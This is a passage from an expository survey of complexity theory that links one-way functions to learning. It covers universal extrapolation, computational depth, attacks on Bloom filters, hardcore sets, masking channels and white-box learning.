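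Qᵗ(x) = Pr[ Uᵗ(r) = x ], for a random t-bit string r.

Real data doesn't come from random programs, but Qᵗ gives reasonable weight to every efficient source. Suppose a source D has a program of d bits, and t is large enough for U to simulate it. With probability 2^(−O(d)), the random bits r happen to begin with that program, and the remaining bits then serve as its coins. So for every possible output y,

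Qᵗ(y) ≥ 2^(−O(d)) · D(y).

This property is called domination. Levin describes the same idea in *The Tale of One-way Functions*, where running randomly chosen programs yields the largest samplable distribution, up to constant factors.

The factor of 2^(−O(d)) is useful despite being small because it applies to the entire sequence, not to each block. For example, if a source always prints the same endless string of bits and has a 20-bit program, then, ignoring the constant in O(d), Qᵗ gives every prefix of this string probability at least 2⁻²⁰. That probability is the product of the probabilities that Qᵗ gives to each correct bit, given the bits before it. Each correct bit with probability ½ or less at least halves the product, so there can be at most 20 such bits in a sequence of any length.

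For random sources, the corresponding measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂( P(x) / Q(x) ).

The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is how many times more likely x is under P than under Q, and the KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average of the ratio's logarithm when x is drawn from P. Because Qᵗ dominates D, the ratio D(x)/Qᵗ(x) is at most 2^(O(d)) for every outcome x, so KL(D‖Qᵗ) is at most O(d).

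The chain rule for KL divergence splits this total into one term per block. Each term is the divergence between the predictions of D and Qᵗ for that block, averaged over the earlier blocks. The terms are never negative and add up to at most O(d), so their average over m blocks is at most O(d)/m.

Take a source with d = 1,000 and m = 1,000,000 blocks, again ignoring constants. The average divergence is at most 0.001. If we pick a block at random, the chance that its divergence is more than ten times this average is at most 10%. Otherwise it is at most 0.01, and we can apply Pinsker's inequality,

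Δ(P, Q) ≤ √( ½ KL(P‖Q) ),

which puts the two predictions within 0.071 of each other. In general, to be within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m = O(d / (δε²)).

With ε = δ = 0.1 and d = 1,000, this is the million blocks we started with.

This calculation holds whether or not one-way functions exist. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting data with random programs, but he set no time limit, so no computer can carry out his method. With the limit, Qᵗ is a samplable distribution with a known program, so we can predict it by the method for known sources. The algorithm finds a random program that would have printed the data so far and lets it continue. This is universal extrapolation, and the KL divergence calculation shows that its predictions are usually close to those of the real source.

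### From a proposal to a proof

Impagliazzo and Levin named universal extrapolation but didn't describe the algorithm in detail. They also stated without proof that if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient algorithm can estimate Qᵗ(x) for typical data. Later authors relied on this work anyway. Liu and Pass, in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020), credit it with the equivalence between one-way functions and the infeasibility of universal extrapolation. Similarly, for distributional inversion, Impagliazzo and Luby published only a proof sketch of a key lemma, as *Coin Flipping of Any Constant Bias Implies One-Way Functions* (2021) points out. The meaning of "universal extrapolation" also varies. In *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026), it means distributional inversion of samplers whose programs are known.

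*Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) gives a formal definition and two proofs. The algorithm in the first proof finds a random program that fits the data, as described above. The algorithm in the second predicts one bit at a time, and seems closer to the original plan. It uses the hashing method to estimate the probability under Qᵗ that a string begins with the data so far, and the probability that it begins with the data followed by a 1. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives an estimate of the probability that the next bit is a 1.

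They also applied universal extrapolation to Eve's problem. Bob's program and key together describe a source, so Eve no longer needs to know the program. For long keys, the length of a fixed program hardly matters, and the number of messages falls from O(s/(ε⁴δ²)) to O(s/(ε²δ)). With a 1,000-bit key and ε = δ = 0.1, it falls from about a billion to about a million, ignoring constants.

The new method also disproved the 2006 paper's claim that Eve must use her knowledge of Bob's program to decide when to stop listening. Naor and Rothblum had argued that this was necessary because Bob could avoid using his key until any particular round. Hirahara and Nanashima let Eve choose her stopping round at random. Bob can still choose which rounds to make hard to predict, but the O(d) bound on the total divergence limits how many there can be.

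### Deep strings

The argument still has a gap, because the inverter works on most outputs of Qᵗ, but a real source might produce the exceptions more often than Qᵗ does. By domination, if the exceptions have probability η under Qᵗ, they have probability at most 2^(O(d))·η under the source. For a short program, we can make η small enough to offset the 2^(O(d)) factor, with running time polynomial in 1/η. But if d includes Bob's 1,000-bit key, η would have to be around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the algorithm would take far too long to run.

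The solution uses a property of individual strings called computational depth. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x, with no time limit, and let qᵗ(x) = −log₂ Qᵗ(x), which is roughly the corresponding length when programs have only t steps. The depth of x is

cdᵗ(x) = qᵗ(x) − K(x).

A string of a thousand zeros is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly and both terms are small. A typical string of 1,000 coin flips is also shallow, because both terms are close to 1,000. An example of a deep string is the alphabetically first of the 1,000-bit strings that have the lowest probability under Qᵗ. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of this length, so that probability is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and qᵗ is at least 1,000. But K is small, because this description of the string is short. Finding the string from the description takes an enormous search, which a program limited to t steps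 cannot complete.

The inverter fails only on deep strings. Suppose its failures have total probability about 2^(−α) under Qᵗ. A program with unlimited time can list them all, so each failure x can be described in about α fewer bits than log₂(1/Qᵗ(x)). Every failure therefore has depth at least about α. By making the inverter more reliable, we get an algorithm that works on every string of depth at most α, in time polynomial in 2^α, t and 1/ε.

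Efficient sources almost never produce deep strings, and a counting argument shows why. Consider the strings with qᵗ(x) = q. By domination, an efficient source outputs each of them with probability at most about 2^(−q). If such a string has depth at least k, some program of at most q − k bits prints it, and there are fewer than 2^(q−k+1) programs that short. Together, these strings have probability of at most about 2^(−k). After adding up over all values of q, Hirahara and Nanashima get

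Pr[ cdᵗ(x) > k ] ≤ 2^(−k + log₂ t + O(d)).

Here d is the length of the source's program, not counting any secret it draws at random. If t is a billion, log₂ t is about 30, and the probability that the depth exceeds 50 is about one in a million, multiplied by a constant that depends on d.

A randomly chosen key is therefore almost always shallow, as are the messages Bob computes from it. In the typical case 2^α is polynomial, and the whole algorithm is efficient. Depth affects only the time it takes to analyse the data. If Bob somehow had a key of depth 900, Eve could need around 2⁹⁰⁰ steps, but she would need no more messages than before. Hirahara and Nanashima acknowledge that the running time also grows exponentially with the depth of the description of the source's program. This is a constant for any one source but might be huge, and prior knowledge about the source reduces the running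 time only mildly.

### Attacking a spam filter

Nobody can run universal extrapolation, because nobody has an efficient inverter for every function, and most cryptographers believe that none exists. But the theorem is useful for proving that a secure system needs one-way functions. We assume that they don't exist, then use the resulting inverters to attack the system. Naor and Rothblum developed their learner to prove in this way that some methods of checking an unreliable computer memory need one-way functions.

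Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, applied the same approach to the Bloom filter, a common data structure that stores a set in less memory than a full list would take. The filter always returns yes for members of the set, but also for a small share of other elements, called false positives. An email provider might keep its list of approved senders in such a filter. A spammer with an account there can test an address by sending mail from it to that account and checking whether it gets through. After some tests, the spammer wants to find many other addresses that the filter wrongly accepts.

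One-way functions prevent this. They can be used to build pseudorandom permutations, which scramble inputs reversibly under a secret key. If the provider scrambles every address before storing it or looking it up, the spammer gains almost nothing by choosing addresses cleverly. The provider needs extra memory only for the key. Naor and Yogev built a version using the AES cipher, which modern processors support in hardware, and found it essentially as fast as insecure filters.

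Without one-way functions, the spammer can defeat the filter. Suppose a filter stores n = 1,000 addresses in m = 4,000 bits. Its error rate is then at least about ε₀ = 2^(−m/n) = 1/16. The spammer tests random addresses and applies an inverter to the function that maps the stored set, the filter's random bits and the tested addresses to the list of addresses and results. This gives a memory that would have produced the same results. There are only 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible memories, so by the Occam bound, any memory that fits enough results agrees with the real one on almost all addresses. The spammer can then search this copy for false positives without testing more addresses on the real filter. The attack takes O(m/ε₀) tests, which is 64,000 times a constant of several hundred in the proof. An ordinary inverter is enough because any memory that fits the results will work.

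A filter that changes its memory after each lookup is harder to attack. For example, it could contain two ordinary filters and switch from one to the other at an unpredictable moment, making what the spammer had learned about the first useless. Naor and Yogev attacked such filters with the 2006 learner for adaptively changing distributions. The spammer learns to simulate the filter, then repeatedly simulates its responses to a batch of random addresses. If an address is accepted in every simulation, the real filter will very probably accept it too, since its response is like one more simulation. Such an address usually exists because some false positives stay accepted however the memory changes. By Naor and Yogev's count, this attack takes O(m/ε₀²) tests.

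The 2006 learner has to know the program it is learning, so a provider might still have been able to protect a filter by keeping its code secret. Hirahara and Nanashima's learner doesn't need the code, and it gives a single attack that works on every such filter. The attack uses O((m + d)/ε₀³) tests, where d is the length of the code in bits, and runs in time polynomial in t, the number of steps taken to generate the code. Without one-way functions, a provider could therefore keep a filter secure only by spending more than polynomially longer on creating it than the spammer spends on attacking it.

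## Are average-case learning and inverting one-way functions the same problem?

The two problems are equivalent if the learner only has to succeed on typical targets. If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom functions, which no efficient learner can predict. Blum, Furst and colleagues proved in *Cryptographic Primitives Based on Hard Learning Problems* (1993) that if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient learner can predict the labels of almost any target that an efficient program picks. In 2023, Hirahara and Nanashima showed that several other learning tasks, some seemingly much harder and some much easier, are also possible exactly when one-way functions don't exist.

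### Drawing the target at random

A class of functions can be hard to learn in Valiant's sense and useless for cryptography. Blum and colleagues imagine a learner for DNF formulas that succeeds on every formula when n is even, and misses only a few scattered formulas when n is odd. This learner doesn't meet Valiant's definition, which requires success on every formula. But if a cipher used random DNF formulas as keys, the same learner would break the cipher for nearly every key.

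They therefore let one efficient program pick the target f and another pick the inputs. The learner receives m labelled examples and a fresh input x, and has to predict f(x). Its success probability is averaged over the choice of target, the examples, the fresh input and its own randomness. As before, a weak learner only has to do slightly better than random guessing. A strong learner can reach a success probability of 1 − 1/nᶜ for every c.

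Even very simple targets may be hard in this sense. One of the 1993 proposals picks two disjoint sets of log n positions each. The label is the exclusive-or of the parity of the bits in the first set and the majority of the bits in the second. With n = 1,024, only 20 bits affect the label. A learner given those 20 positions could fill in a table of about a million entries, but there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to choose the two sets. Blum and colleagues believed that even weak prediction from random examples would require "profoundly new ideas", although membership queries make the problem easy.

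### Labelled examples as a pseudorandom string

The proof turns the learning problem into a candidate pseudorandom generator. The seed contains the coin flips that pick the target, followed by m random inputs. The generator outputs the m inputs unchanged, followed by their labels. If picking the target takes p coin flips and each input has n bits, the seed has p + mn bits and the output has mn + m bits, so the output is longer whenever m > p. For example, with 128 coin flips and 200 inputs of 128 bits each, the generator stretches 25,728 bits to 25,800.

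Without one-way functions, this generator can't be secure, so some efficient test T distinguishes its output from random strings. Suppose T outputs 1 on 60% of the generator's outputs and 50% of random strings. Consider strings in which the first i labels are correct and the rest are coin flips. With i = 0 the whole string is random, and with i = 200 it is an output of the generator. As i increases from 0 to 200, T's rate of outputting 1 rises from 50% to 60%, or by 0.05 percentage points per step on average.

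We can use T to predict the label of a fresh input x:

1. Pick i at random from 0 to 199. Put i labelled examples first, then x, then random inputs with random labels.
2. Run T twice, once with the label of x set to 0 and once with it set to 1.
3. If T outputs 1 in only one of the two runs, predict the label used in that run. Otherwise flip a coin.

Let a be the probability that T outputs 1 when x has the right label, and b the probability when it has the wrong one. The prediction is right with probability ½ + (a − b)/2. A coin-flip label is right half the time, so replacing it with the correct label raises T's rate from (a + b)/2 to a, which is also an increase of (a − b)/2. The predictor therefore beats a coin flip by exactly the size of the step, and is right 50.05% of the time on average. In general, a test with advantage γ gives a predictor with advantage γ/m, which is enough for weak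 learning. (The 1993 proof searches for a good position i by experiment. The random choice of i comes from the version by Goldberg and colleagues.)

The same hard targets also give a cipher in which the shared key is the target f. To send a bit b, the sender draws random inputs until one has the label b and sends that input. This takes about two tries if the labels are balanced. The receiver decrypts by computing f on the input. An attacker who can have chosen messages encrypted gets labelled examples of f, and decrypting a new ciphertext means predicting its label.

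### From a slight advantage to high accuracy

The argument above applies to uniformly random inputs and gives only a slight advantage. Blum and colleagues remove both limits by inverting a function instead of distinguishing its output from random. The function takes the coin flips used to sample the target and the inputs, and outputs the inputs with their labels. Given m labelled examples, an inverter returns coin flips for some target f′ that labels them all correctly.

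Our example has at most 2¹²⁸ targets, so by the Occam bound, about 9,300 labeled examples are enough that, with probability at least 99%, any such f′ has error at most 1%. If the inverter also fails 1% of the time, f′ labels a fresh input correctly with probability at least 97%. An ordinary inverter is enough because any target that fits the examples will do.

If weak learning is possible for all efficiently generated targets, then so is strong learning. The weak learner breaks every candidate pseudorandom function, so one-way functions don't exist, and the resulting inverters give strong learners.

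### Tasks that are easy or hard together

Hirahara and Nanashima extended this to a list of tasks. Each of the following is efficiently solvable on average if and only if no infinitely-often one-way function exists:

- **Learning changing distributions:** imitating a source like Naor and Rothblum's Bob without knowing its program.
- **Distribution learning:** modelling an unknown samplable distribution from independent samples.
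- **Agnostic learning:** predicting labels nearly as well as the best possible function, when an unknown efficient program with a random secret generates the inputs and labels together.
- **Weak learning with queries:** weakly predicting a target on uniformly random inputs, when the learner knows how the target was drawn.

An efficient method for the last task would give efficient methods for all the others, even though the last task looks much easier. Its labels are free of noise, its inputs are as simple as possible, and a slight advantage is enough. An agnostic learner can't choose its inputs and has to cope with noisy labels, for which the linear algebra used to learn parities from clean labels fails. Distribution learning seems to require even more, because the learner has to reproduce whole samples instead of predicting one bit.

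The conversion always follows the same steps. A weak learner with queries yields distributional inverters, these make universal extrapolation possible, and universal extrapolation solves the other tasks. Some equivalences of this kind are textbook results when computing time is unlimited, but for efficient learners, the main example known before 2023 was boosting, which turns weak learners into strong ones.

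The equivalences concern learners that can handle all polynomial-size circuits, and they can fail for smaller classes. For example, finite automata are easy to learn with queries but hard to learn from examples alone if RSA is secure. Hirahara and Nanashima leave open whether similar equivalences hold for restricted classes of circuits. Many known algorithms for such classes need queries and uniformly random inputs, and they could become more useful in practice if similar equivalences do hold.

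### Cheating learners

Universal extrapolation doesn't solve agnostic learning directly. Suppose that there is no input to look at and that each label is 1 with probability 2/3. Always predicting 1 is right 2/3 of the time. Universal extrapolation instead produces a random next label with nearly the right probabilities, so it outputs 1 about two-thirds of the time and is right with probability

(2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9.

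It models the source almost perfectly and still predicts worse than a constant.

Hirahara and Nanashima fix this by first designing a "cheating learner" which, before predicting a label, may draw any number of independent samples from that label's true distribution given everything seen so far. For agnostic learning, it draws about 1/ε² samples and predicts the majority. In the example, the majority of 101 samples is 1 more than 99.9% of the time, so the cheating learner's accuracy is almost exactly 2/3. To get a real learner, they replace each of these samples with a run of universal extrapolation.

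This method reduces designing a learner to a much easier problem. For example, anyone given samples of tomorrow's weather can list the three most likely outcomes and their probabilities. If one-way functions don't exist, an efficient learner can therefore do nearly as well from past data. Hirahara and Nanashima suggest "Learnabilica" as a more cheerful name for Pessiland.

Their general theorem is wasteful for agnostic learning, because it requires the whole batch of about 1/ε² simulated samples to be close to a batch of real ones. For a source with an s-bit secret, it needs on the order of s/ε⁵ examples. A second argument shows that far fewer are enough. If the predicted distribution of a label is within total variation distance Δ of the true one, choosing the likelier label under the prediction costs at most 2Δ in accuracy, however many samples the learner draws to find it. By the earlier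 bound on KL divergence and Pinsker's inequality, the average of Δ over m rounds is at most about √(s/m). This is below ε once

m = O(s/ε²),

which is optimal up to a constant factor. With a 1,000-bit secret and ε = 0.1, the number of examples falls from about 100 million to about 100,000, ignoring constants.

The learner predicts nearly as well as any function on n bits, including those that no efficient program can compute. This is possible because an efficient program generates the data, and the majority vote comes close to the best possible prediction from the input. The same guarantee would be impossible for arbitrary data, because some functions have no efficient approximation.

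The 1993 learner doesn't work in this setting because it requires the target to be independent of the inputs. If one program generates both, it can draw a random NP puzzle and output examples that encode it, as in Pitt and Valiant's proof. The 1993 learner is also proper, meaning that it outputs a target from the original class. A proper learner for such joint distributions would solve NP problems on average and so rule out Pessiland. Hirahara and Nanashima's learner avoids this obstacle because it is improper.

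### Boosting and hardcore sets

Robert Schapire showed in 1990 how to turn a weak learner into a strong one. A boosting algorithm runs the weak learner many times, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier hypotheses got wrong, and then combines the hypotheses, typically by a vote. Boosting works for one class at a time and doesn't use cryptography. But the weak learner has to succeed on all the reweighted distributions, even if we only care about uniformly random inputs.

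To see why, suppose a target equals 1 on 60% of the inputs and follows a pseudorandom function on the other 40%. Always predicting 1 is correct on the first part and on half of the second, for 80% accuracy. No efficient learner can do noticeably better. A booster would give increasing weight to the 40%, where the weak learner has no advantage. A weak learner for all polynomial-size circuits can't have this problem, because it would also have to learn the pseudorandom function when that function is the whole target.

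Smooth boosting limits how much weight any example can receive, so the weak learner needs to work only on distributions that are not too concentrated. However, *The sample complexity of smooth boosting* (Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues, 2024) proved that if the weak learner has advantage γ, smooth boosting can require about 1/γ² times as many examples as the weak learner, up to logarithmic factors. For γ = 0.01, that is about 10,000 times as many. If the weak learner works on every distribution, about 1/γ = 100 times as many are enough, but no known efficient booster achieves this.

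Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma of 1995 states that every hard function resembles the 60/40 example. Take a class C of predictors, such as circuits of limited size, and suppose that a function is hard enough that even votes among a moderate number of predictors in C err on at least a fraction δ of inputs. Then there is a hardcore set containing a fraction 2δ of the inputs, on which no predictor in C is right with probability above ½ + ε. (In general, the set may include some inputs only partially, with weights between 0 and 1.) In the example, δ is 20% and the hardcore set is the unpredictable 40%. Impagliazzo's original proof gave a set of size δ, which Thomas Holenstein later improved to 2δ.

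Adam Klivans and Rocco Servedio observed that smooth boosting proves the contrapositive of this lemma. If there is no hardcore set, then for every large set of inputs, some predictor in C has an advantage on that set. A booster can combine O(log(1/δ)/ε²) of these predictors into one that is correct on a 1 − δ fraction of all inputs.

The combined predictor is larger than its parts, so a function that is hard for circuits of size s is guaranteed a hardcore set only against circuits of size about γ²s, where γ is the advantage. Blanc and colleagues proved that this loss in size is unavoidable. Their argument starts from the majority of k bits. On any set containing a constant share of the inputs, some single bit agrees with the majority more than half the time, by a margin on the order of 1/√k. But no function of k/2 of the bits agrees with the majority on 80% of all inputs.

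The hardcore lemma is about whether a good predictor exists in C, not whether a learner can find it. A pseudorandom function counts as easy under the lemma, because a small circuit with the key built in predicts it perfectly. The lemma therefore doesn't produce one-way functions by itself.

### Hiding a function with noise

We can add noise to the labels instead of giving some inputs more weight. This is useful for agnostic learning, where the input distribution may be fixed but the labels can be arbitrary. *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* (2009) used this idea to show that constructions of hardcore sets with the optimal size 2δ are boosting algorithms for agnostic learners.

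*Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala, 2026) bases a more general theory on noise. A masking channel flips each label f(x) with a probability that depends on x, so that no predictor in C can distinguish the noisy labels from coin flips. In the 60/40 example, the channel can replace the labels on the easy 60% of inputs with coin flips and leave the others unchanged, so it flips 30% of all labels.

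If such a channel exists, f is hard. A predictor in C is wrong on about 50% of the noisy labels, and the noise accounts for at most 30 percentage points of this, so the predictor must be wrong on at least 20% of the true labels. A function that can be hidden with less noise is harder to predict.

Gopalan and colleagues proved that the best certificate of this kind is exact if we measure hardness by a suitable loss. For labels y = ±1, one case of their theorem is

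min E[ max(0, 1 − y·g(x)) ] + ε‖λ‖₁ = max E[ μ(x) ].

On the left, g is a weighted sum of predictors in C, and ‖λ‖₁ is the total size of its weights. The expectation is the hinge loss, a standard substitute for the error rate that is easier to minimise. On the right, μ(x) is a weight between 0 and 1 for each input, chosen so that every predictor in C has correlation at most ε with the labels after weighting. In the example, ignoring ε, the constant g = 1 has loss 2 on the 20% of inputs labelled −1 and loss 0 elsewhere, for an average of 0.4. The best μ is 1 on the hardcore set and 0 elsewhere, which also averages 0.4. The hinge loss here is twice the 20% error rate, which explains the 2 in Holenstein's 2δ.

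When there are more than two possible labels, they can be hard to predict without looking uniformly random on any large set of inputs. Suppose that there are ten, and that for each input a learner can rule out one but knows nothing about which of the other nine is correct. It guesses wrong 8/9 of the time, yet the labels don't look uniformly random, because the excluded label never occurs. Gopalan and colleagues show that a different certificate of hardness still exists. If every sufficiently simple predictor errs with probability at least δ, then we can change the labels with probability at least 10δ/9 without any of these predictors being able to detect the change. For two labels the corresponding figure is 2δ, which we get by flipping every label on the hardcore set.

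A single model of the labels can also yield nearly optimal masking channels for many measures of noise at once. This model is an omnipredictor, meaning that simple adjustments to its output make it competitive with the best predictor in C for each of many loss functions.

### What a learner may miss

A learner can succeed on average and still fail completely on some targets. With 99% overall accuracy, it might be perfect on 98% of targets and no better than chance on the other 2%. Blum and colleagues prove that, for at least 80% of targets, repeated runs of any learner with 99% overall accuracy will almost certainly find a hypothesis with at most 10% error. Better inverters can reduce the share of missed targets below any chosen 1/nᶜ, but not to zero. If the program draws a particular 128-bit key with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, the learner could fail on that key every time and its average accuracy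 would barely change.

The data, including any noise, must also come from an efficient process. Hirahara and Nanashima point out that their agnostic learner can fail if an adversary corrupts the labels of a random target with noise that no efficient program could produce. They consider the restriction natural, since an adversary in the physical world presumably must also compute the noise efficiently.

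*Learning Theory in Heuristica and Pessiland* (Nanashima, 2023) gives strong evidence that standard methods can't extend these results to every target, even partially. The evidence concerns relativizing proofs, which remain valid if every algorithm gains access to the same extra source of answers. The proofs of the 2023 equivalences relativize, as do almost all reductions in theoretical computer science.

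## What changes if the learner must succeed on every target, or can read the generator's code?

If a learner must succeed on every target, the absence of one-way functions may not be enough. Their absence gives inverters that work on typical inputs, and these give learners that work on typical targets. To cover the exceptions, a learner would have to break auxiliary-input one-way functions, a weaker kind of cryptography. Even the absence of these functions may not be enough unless the learner can also read the code of the program that produces the data.

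### A function for every public string

Formally, an auxiliary-input one-way function is a family of functions f_z, efficiently computable from z and x, such that for every efficient inverter A and every constant c, there are infinitely many public strings z for which

Pr[ f_z(A(z, f_z(x))) = f_z(x) ] < 1/|z|ᶜ,

where x is random and |z| is the length of z. The hard strings may be extremely rare, and they may differ from one inverter to the next.

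For example, let z be a graph and let x be a way of shuffling the names of its vertices. The output f_z(x) is the renamed graph, and inverting f_z means finding a renaming that turns z into that graph. This is easy for most graphs, because details such as the number of neighbours help to tell the vertices apart. But if no efficient algorithm can do it for every graph, this family is an auxiliary-input one-way function. (An inverter that worked even occasionally on each graph could match any two copies of a graph. We would shuffle the second copy at random, run the inverter, and repeat until it succeeded.)

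Such a family is no use for building a cipher, because the user would have to find a hard graph, and a graph that is hard for one attacker might be easy for another.

The usual constructions of pseudorandom functions from one-way functions work for each auxiliary input z separately, so auxiliary-input one-way functions yield pseudorandom functions with a public string z and a secret key. Once z and the key are fixed, a small circuit computes the function, so a learner that succeeds on every small circuit would break all of these functions, even if it needed membership queries. Such a learner can exist only if there are no auxiliary-input one-way functions.

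The converse is doubtful because an inverter sees z, while a learner sees only examples. *On basing ZK ≠ BPP on the hardness of PAC learning* (Xiao, 2009) shows that this difference matters by constructing an oracle, an imaginary source of answers that every algorithm can consult. Relative to this oracle, no auxiliary-input one-way functions exist, but learning small circuits is still hard.

Xiao's oracle includes a function R_z for each n-bit string z. With probability 2^(−n/2), R_z is random, and otherwise it is always 0. For n = 100, about 10¹⁵ of the 10³⁰ functions are random. A learner that sees examples of one of these random functions can't find its name z, and without z the labels look like random bits. An inverter, however, has the code of the circuit it must invert, so it can work out which names the circuit looks up often. It can then give those names to the oracle, which answers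 even very hard questions about the functions they name. Therefore, no relativizing proof can show that the absence of auxiliary-input one-way functions makes every target learnable.

### Learning from the code

In white-box learning, the learner receives a circuit S that turns random bits r into an input S₀(r) and a label S₁(r). It must predict labels with accuracy within ε of the best possible function's, even if that function can't be computed efficiently. Having the code doesn't make this trivial, because an RSA public key is enough to generate labelled examples but not to label new inputs.

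Goldberg and colleagues prove that white-box learning is possible for every such circuit if and only if no auxiliary-input one-way functions exist. If none exist, one algorithm can sample nearly uniform preimages for any circuit whose code it sees, because the hashing argument for distributional inversion still works when the inverter receives a public string. To label an input x, the learner repeatedly samples random bits r′ with S₀(r′) = x and takes a majority vote of the labels S₁(r′), as in Applebaum and colleagues' argument.

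Let the inverter's error be ε⁴ in total variation distance. Computing the label from r′ can't increase this distance, so x with the label S₁(r′) is within ε⁴ of a true labelled example. So the label has the right probabilities to within ε², except on inputs with total probability at most ε².

With ε = 0.1, the probabilities are off by at most one percentage point, except on 1% of inputs. If the likelier label has a true probability above 52%, each vote goes to it with probability above 51%, and the majority of many votes almost certainly selects it. If its probability is 52% or less, choosing the other label raises the error by at most four percentage points. The total increase in error is at most five points, within the allowed ten.

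With 8n·log(1/δ)/ε⁴ votes, the majority is wrong on any given clear-cut input with probability at most δ/2ⁿ. The learner can therefore fix the random choices for all the votes in advance, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting circuit outputs the likelier label on every clear-cut input where the inverter is accurate.

For the other direction, assume that white-box learning is possible, and let G_z be a candidate auxiliary-input generator that stretches n bits to 2n. We write a sampler that picks a random seed v and a random position i. The example is z, i and the first i − 1 bits of G_z(v), and the label is the next bit. A predictor with unlimited time is right with probability at least ½ + 1/(8n), because G_z produces only a tiny share of all 2n-bit strings. The learner can get within 1/n² of this, so for large n its hypothesis also beats a coin flip by a noticeable margin, which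 no hypothesis can do on truly random strings. Checking the hypothesis at a random position therefore distinguishes the outputs of G_z from random strings, for every z.

This direction relies on the learner having to compete with all functions. If the learner only has to match the best circuit of some fixed polynomial size, that circuit might do no better than chance on G_z, and then the learner would not have to either. The absence of auxiliary-input one-way functions is still enough for this easier task, but nobody knows whether their absence is necessary. Xiao raised the question in 2009, and Goldberg and colleagues list it as open.

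### When the code is a public key

The answer is more complete for sources that might arise naturally. Liu, Mazor and Pass showed in *On White-Box Learning and Public-Key Encryption* (2025) that the same learning problem characterises two kinds of cryptography, depending on whether the learner is given the generator's code. In this problem, a small circuit C predicts the labels produced by a sampler P with error at most n⁻¹⁰, and the learner must find a circuit that is right with probability at least 2/3. The pair (P, C) must be computationally shallow, as the outputs of efficient processes almost always are.

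If the learner receives the code of P, then public-key encryption exists if and only if no efficient learner solves every instance of this problem. If the learner receives only samples, the same statement holds with one-way functions in place of public-key encryption.

Encryption gives hard instances by Kearns and Valiant's method, with encryption as the sampler and decryption as the small circuit. To get encryption from a hard learning problem, Liu and colleagues let two parties agree on a secret as follows:

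1. Alice runs a random program of at most 2n bits for a limited time and interprets its output as a pair of circuits P and C. She tests C on samples from P, and replaces both with trivial circuits if C makes too many errors.
2. She sends P to Bob.
3. Bob runs P to get an input x with a label s, and sends back x.
4. Alice computes C(x), which almost always equals s.

An eavesdropper sees P and x. If she could guess s reliably, her program would be a white-box learner for all the pairs that Alice might pick, except a set with very small total probability. By the counting argument used earlier for inverters, the pairs in that set would be deep, so her program would work on every shallow pair. Breaking a typical run of the protocol is therefore as hard as solving the worst shallow instance. Known techniques turn this protocol into full public-key encryption, with P as the public key.

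How much it helps to read the code thus depends on which cryptography exists. If public-key encryption exists, some shallow sources cannot be learned even by a learner who reads their code. If one-way functions exist but public-key encryption does not, a learner who reads the code can learn all of these sources (at infinitely many input lengths), including some that nobody could learn from samples alone.

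Proving that the code makes no difference would mean constructing public-key encryption from any one-way function. Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed in 1989 that no relativizing proof can do this. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) proves an equivalence between the existence of one-way functions and the hardness of estimating the length of the shortest program that predicts the labels. This equivalence also requires that the learner not know the source's description.

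Liu and colleagues' problem generalises learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering a hidden vector from linear equations that each contain a small error. Many proposed public-key systems depend on LWE. If LWE is hard, white-box learning is hard even when the labels are nearly linear functions of the inputs. The converse is unproven, so the assumption that white-box learning is hard may be strictly safer. White-box learning of polynomials of any constant degree reduces to the linear case. Polynomials of degree n^ε, for any constant ε > 0, are as hard to learn as general circuits. If they also reduced to the linear case, public-key encryption would essentially require the structure of LWE.

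### Five learning paradises

White-box learning also helps to compare learners that see only data. Goldberg and colleagues describe five "learning paradises", each of which assumes that one of the following tasks is efficiently solvable:

1. Extrapolation of the output of any efficient source.
2. Distribution learning for any samplable distribution.
3. Agnostic learning of circuits of a given size, on any samplable distribution of labelled examples.
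4. PAC learning of circuits of a given size with membership queries, on inputs from any samplable distribution.
5. Weak average-case learning of circuits of a given size, from random examples.

Only weak average-case learning allows the learner to miss targets altogether. Each task on the list, if solvable, makes the next one solvable.

An extrapolator can be used to learn a distribution because independent samples form a sequence in which every block has the same distribution. The learner collects samples and stores only those before a random cutoff. Each time it runs the extrapolator on the stored samples with fresh randomness, it gets a new sample from nearly the target distribution.

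Xiao (2010), in *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, proved that distribution learning implies agnostic learning. The learner first learns a sampler for the joint distribution of inputs and labels. A white-box learner then uses the sampler's code to learn agnostically. Such a learner exists because distribution learning also breaks every auxiliary-input pseudorandom function. To break one, we reuse the earlier test for telling an unknown function O from a random one. We learn a sampler for pairs (x, O(x)) and check the label it gives to an input that the learner hasn't seen.

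Agnostic learning implies PAC learning with queries, because the target itself makes no errors and the learner doesn't have to use its queries. The last implication takes more work, because the average-case learner can't make queries. If a PAC learner with queries exists, it breaks every pseudorandom function, so one-way functions don't exist. The 1993 theorem then gives average-case learning from random examples.

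The reverse implications are either open or face barriers. Weak average-case learning is possible exactly when infinitely-often one-way functions don't exist, while learning every target also rules out auxiliary-input one-way functions. In 2022, Hirahara and Nanashima constructed an oracle relative to which auxiliary-input one-way functions exist even though heuristics solve NP problems on average, with a small share of wrong answers. In that setting, typical targets are learnable but some are not.

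The same oracle limits the running time of universal extrapolation. The learners that Hirahara and Nanashima built in 2023 work on every target, but their running time grows exponentially with the computational depth of the source's secret. Learners that took polynomial time on every target would break all auxiliary-input one-way functions. No relativizing proof can show that such learners exist, even if we assume that NP is easy on average in the sense above. Hirahara and Nanashima therefore conclude that an improvement needs "fundamentally new ideas".

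The barrier depends on the heuristics being allowed to give wrong answers. If they instead solve NP problems on average and report failure on the few inputs they can't solve, then according to Goldberg and colleagues, extrapolation is possible, and so are all five paradises. In 2025, Hirahara and Nanashima showed that if NP is easy on average, every samplable distribution can be learned, including ones that change over time.

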